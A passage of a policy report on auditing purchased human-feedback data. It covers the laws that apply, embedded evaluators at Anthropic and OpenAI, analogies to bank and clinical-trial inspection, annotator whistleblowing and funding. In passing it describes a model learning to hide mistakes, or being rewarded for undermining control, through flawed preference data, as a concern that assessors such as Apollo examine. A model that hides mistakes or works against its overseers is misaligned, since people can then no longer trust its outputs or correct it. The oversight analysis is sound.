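The claim that well-treated annotators judge more carefully is the least tested part of the argument. The experiments on pay and time limits had mixed results, and none used preference comparisons. The case for avoiding extreme pressure is stronger, since the Brazilian workers who had 90 seconds to judge a post often turned to ChatGPT, and Marites's colleagues moved one another's mice. Fear may matter too, because an annotator afraid to complain about pay may also be afraid to report that two guidelines contradict each other. Workers at Sama told Fairwork that they kept quiet because the company might not renew their contracts.

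Even careful annotators can give the wrong feedback. Rested, well-paid annotators can share a preference for flattery, and someone doing excellent work on a nurse's account may not be a nurse. Decent working conditions probably remove some causes of bad feedback, but a developer can't use a labor certificate to determine whether a particular batch is sound.

A developer could test the argument while going through certification. It could randomly choose which vendor teams get the improvements first, as Boudreau did with safety committees, then have an outside panel back-check comparisons from both groups.

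## Could laws or independent assessors make such audits work?

No law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois appears to require an AI developer to check the human feedback it buys. Some laws require developers to describe their training data or their plans for preventing catastrophes, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits starting in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside researchers into their offices, where someone could compare a vendor's records with what the developer did with the data. So far, these researchers' assignments concern how models behave rather than where the feedback came from.

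### What the laws require

Of existing laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to making such audits work. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document "the type and provenance of data" they train on and how they obtained it. A voluntary code of practice adds a form on which developers also describe the methods and resources used to annotate data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. A developer that filled in the form honestly would have to mention its labeling vendors, at least in general terms.

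Regulators see this documentation only when they ask for it, and no outsider has to verify it. The European Commission can fine a company for giving it misleading information, which discourages lying. But if a vendor claims that registered nurses made all its medical comparisons, and the developer repeats the claim in good faith, the Act doesn't clearly oblige the developer to check it.

Developers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", mainly so that copyright holders and others can protect their rights. Google's summary lists human-preference data but doesn't identify whose preferences they were. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, go further by requiring providers to manage steps including "annotation, labelling, cleaning". A general-purpose chatbot doesn't fall under those rules just because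 it is powerful.

The EU's due diligence directive requires large companies to look for harm in their supply chains, which would include labeling vendors. Amendments adopted in early 2026 postponed it until July 2029 and limited it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. The directive covers "adverse impacts" on human rights and the environment, so a developer would have to act if a vendor denied annotators a living wage, but not if the vendor sold chatbot answers as human judgments.

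California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model could help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the main duties: publishing a safety framework, reporting on each new model before release, sending risk assessments to the state and reporting critical incidents. The framework must describe risk thresholds, mitigations, outside assessments, governance and security for the model's weights, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, and that list doesn't include purchased feedback. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish "the sources or owners of the datasets" they train on, whether they bought them and what types of labels they contain, but not who did the labeling.

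Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law and New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follow the same template as SB 53. They therefore have much the same gap. Illinois adds an independent auditor. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, summarizes the auditor's task as checking "compliance with the Frontier AI Framework". The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, which must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

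The auditor thus checks whether the developer followed its own written framework. LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*, lists cybersecurity, internal governance and third-party evaluations among the topics the framework must cover, but not data suppliers. If a framework leaves out labeling vendors, the auditor has no clear reason to visit them.

Lawmakers had a fair reason to focus on catastrophes, because a threshold of 50 deaths is far easier to define in law than a careless preference judgment by an annotator. Requiring audits without an agreed standard would probably produce mostly paperwork. But some feedback bears directly on catastrophic risk. Annotators help teach a model when to refuse questions about weapons, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, both of which depend partly on what training rewarded.

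A developer could therefore bring feedback under these laws voluntarily, for example by promising in its framework to verify every month who made 1% of its safety comparisons. In California, a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53. In Illinois, an auditor would have to test the promise starting in 2028. The risk of penalties also gives developers a reason not to make such promises, so a legislature that wanted these checks would probably have to add feedback to the list of required topics.

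### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because serious problems can arise earlier in development and many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. The argument applies well to feedback, which the developer receives before the model learns from it.

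In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that embedded evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Human feedback is part of a training pipeline, so a broad reading of the promise would include it. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive "employee-like access". The company also gave training information as an example of what it can't share publicly for commercial reasons.

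For its first long assessment at Anthropic, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for more than eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which has little to do with vendors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

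METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers of Intertek's reports on V.K. Garment had no such warning. Anthropic still has a lot of control, however. It could redact any non-public information from METR's report. Under the arrangement announced in October, it can't veto findings and can require redactions only in set categories, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories.

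OpenAI named four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows redactions of confidential information and delays before publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of each assignment.

| Assessor | Assignment | Particular limits | Access to training data |
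|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessment by six staff | Anthropic decides what its redaction categories cover | Training pipelines, under Amodei's promise |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, over four months | OpenAI has to confirm what employees say | "Relevant" training data |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior during the largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI chose the run | Records of that run |
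| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests, over six weeks | Nothing on internal-only models | Transcripts of past training runs |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers | Monitors training runs |

None of these assignments appears to include labeling vendors. Apollo's comes closest because it includes checking whether training rewards a model for undermining control. If annotators had consistently preferred answers that hid a mistake, the reward model would have taught the main model to hide mistakes. Apollo could find that preference in the training data, but someone would have to trace the data back to the vendor to learn whether it came from confusing guidelines, tired annotators or a chatbot.

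Apollo also can't publish what it learns only from OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a batch of comparisons looked machine-made. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and the assessor couldn't get the vendor's records, the assessor could report the refusal but not the allegation. Bima B., the auditor in Indonesia, similarly had to leave out the pregnant workers because he couldn't confirm their story.

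Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). That is a reasonable answer for a pilot a few days old, but EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding even on its own questions.

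The assessors could test how much access the companies will give. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's staff can request more access and will publish their requests and which ones OpenAI declined. Requesting the delivery records for one batch of comparisons would take little effort, and even a refusal would be informative.

### Inspectors who can follow the work

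Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners have powers METR lacks. A bank can't send them away or edit their reports, although the reports are usually confidential. Under the Bank Service Company Act, American regulators can also examine a company that processes a bank's transactions, as if the bank did the work itself. An equivalent rule for AI would let an assessor at OpenAI continue the inquiry at Mercor.

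Clinical trials are an even closer comparison, because drug companies buy data about people from the contractors who run them. Regulators can inspect a contractor and compare the results it submitted with each patient's original records. In 2014, French inspectors did this at a GVK Biosciences site in Hyderabad, India, and concluded that staff had manipulated heart recordings, apparently for at least five years. The European Medicines Agency then recommended suspending about 700 medicines that relied on the site's studies, counting different forms and strengths separately. GVK disputed the findings, and the agency had no evidence that any of the medicines was unsafe or ineffective.

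The inspectors could do this because trial sites must keep their original records for years. For an annotator, the original records would be the signed choice, the guidelines in force and the login data. No law seems to require labeling vendors to keep any of these. A law that only required record-keeping would also avoid the hardest problem, which is deciding what a good preference is.

Existing proposals for auditing AI companies focus on the developer. The most detailed, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) by Miles Brundage and colleagues, sets out four levels of assurance, from short audits with limited access to continuous ones that could detect deliberate deception by the company. An auditor at the top level would probably also need vendors' records, because a developer can pass on a vendor's false claims without knowing they are false. Vincent's proposed records of who contributed what to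 a model cover vendors better, but the proposal doesn't provide for anyone to inspect them. No published proposal seems to combine independent audits with such records in enough detail for a legislature to adopt it.

### Rivals that share a vendor

Developers have good reason to keep vendors' records secret. A list of current projects shows what a developer is trying to teach its models, and the guidelines often show where the models fail.

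The reaction to Meta's investment in Scale AI in June 2025 shows how seriously developers take this. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with it that year and was preparing to leave. OpenAI ended its work with Scale, but said it had started winding that work down before the deal. Scale said that it remained independent and would protect its customers' information.

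Google's reaction suggests that a developer will give up an important supplier when the danger is serious enough. Google apparently hadn't left Scale over the spam in Bulba Experts more than a year earlier. Perhaps Scale's filters worked, or perhaps Google never learned how much spam there was. A shared auditor could have told Google, but would also have known the secrets of every company that used Scale.

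Developers have already accepted a similar assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR states that, apart from the exceptions noted in the report, no company redacted anything important to its conclusions. This is the best evidence that rivals can share an auditor. However, the later report on Anthropic suggests that competition could still limit disclosure, because the company justified its redactions as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

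An audit of provenance could use much less sensitive information. Suppose an auditor samples 300 comparisons from a vendor and finds that 12 came from someone other than the registered annotator. The auditor could publish the 4% rate, with an uncertainty range of roughly 2% to 7%, without revealing what the comparisons were about. A report on quality would be harder to write safely, because a reader can't judge a claim about biased medical answers without learning something about the questions.

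An auditor with access to several developers is also an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, and in May they systematically probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive but called both incidents near-misses. An auditor can reduce the danger by examining records on the vendor's own computers and taking away only the results.

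Vendors also object because their lists of qualified specialists are among their most valuable assets, and a developer that obtained the names could hire the specialists directly. Requiring the auditor to keep the names from developers would largely solve this. If several developers jointly decided to drop a vendor, they could also face an antitrust complaint, so each might have to read the shared report and decide alone.

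### Annotators who want to report a problem

Annotators usually sign confidentiality agreements, and the new state laws do little to protect those who want to report bad feedback. SB 53 bars a developer from using a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the authorities. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* notes that SB 53's worker protections apply to employees of frontier developers, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois protections as being for employees too. Someone who compares answers for OpenAI as a contractor for Mercor would normally fall outside both sets of protections.

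Other laws offer partial protection. The EU's whistleblower directive covers freelancers and people who work for a company's suppliers, and since August 2026 it has applied to violations of the AI Act. But a vendor that sells chatbot answers as human work may not be violating the AI Act. American trade secret law allows anyone, including a contractor, to disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, and selling fake human feedback could well be fraud. However, the law doesn't stop a platform from closing the account of an annotator who reports, and it doesn't cover disclosures to a private auditor or the developer.

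A developer could fill much of this gap in its contract with the vendor. The contract could exempt reports to the auditor from confidentiality and require the vendor to justify to the auditor any decision to remove someone who had made a report. The auditor would have to be careful about which details it disclosed, because if only ten specialists work on a project, a complaint about one guideline may be enough to identify its author. The V.K. Garment case shows that workers can suffer when managers want to know who talked.

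### Speed and money

Yearly audits are too infrequent for much of this work. If auditors spend two weeks a year at a vendor, they have about a 15% chance ((6 + 2) / 52) of being there for any part of a six-week labeling project that starts at a random time. To check projects they missed, they would depend on the records the vendor had kept, and Outlier deletes most of its screen captures after seven days. Small monthly samples would suit short projects better than a large annual visit.

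Developers racing to release models don't need to wait for an auditor, who can draw samples while the work continues and interrupt it only for a serious problem. Delays after the auditor finds a problem matter more. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. For bad feedback, that is acceptable if the developer hears about it immediately. If the developer learns of it only from the final report, the model may have finished training on the batch.

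The cost looks manageable. Mercor and Surge AI together take in roughly $2.4 billion a year, so a 1% fee on their sales would raise $24 million. That would pay for about 180 rounds of 480 back-checks at the Marlin project's rate of $280 a task. Checks on identity or guidelines would cost much less. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Spread evenly, their combined spending would be at least $400 million a year, almost 17 times what the fee would raise.

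It is harder to get companies to pay without letting them choose the auditor. Anthropic picked Accenture, which also helps businesses adopt AI, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though both receive free computing. Gyges argues that METR still isn't independent, because its staff have friends at AI companies and Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR disclosed the social ties itself, which is evidence of its honesty but doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

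A common pool like Gujarat's would stop companies from choosing their own auditors, but a developer that refused to join would save the fee and keep its vendors private. A government could prevent this by making the fee compulsory, as the United States does for national banks, which pay for their own federal supervision. Anthropic plans to suggest by mid-December 2026 what governments could do about evaluators' funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes.
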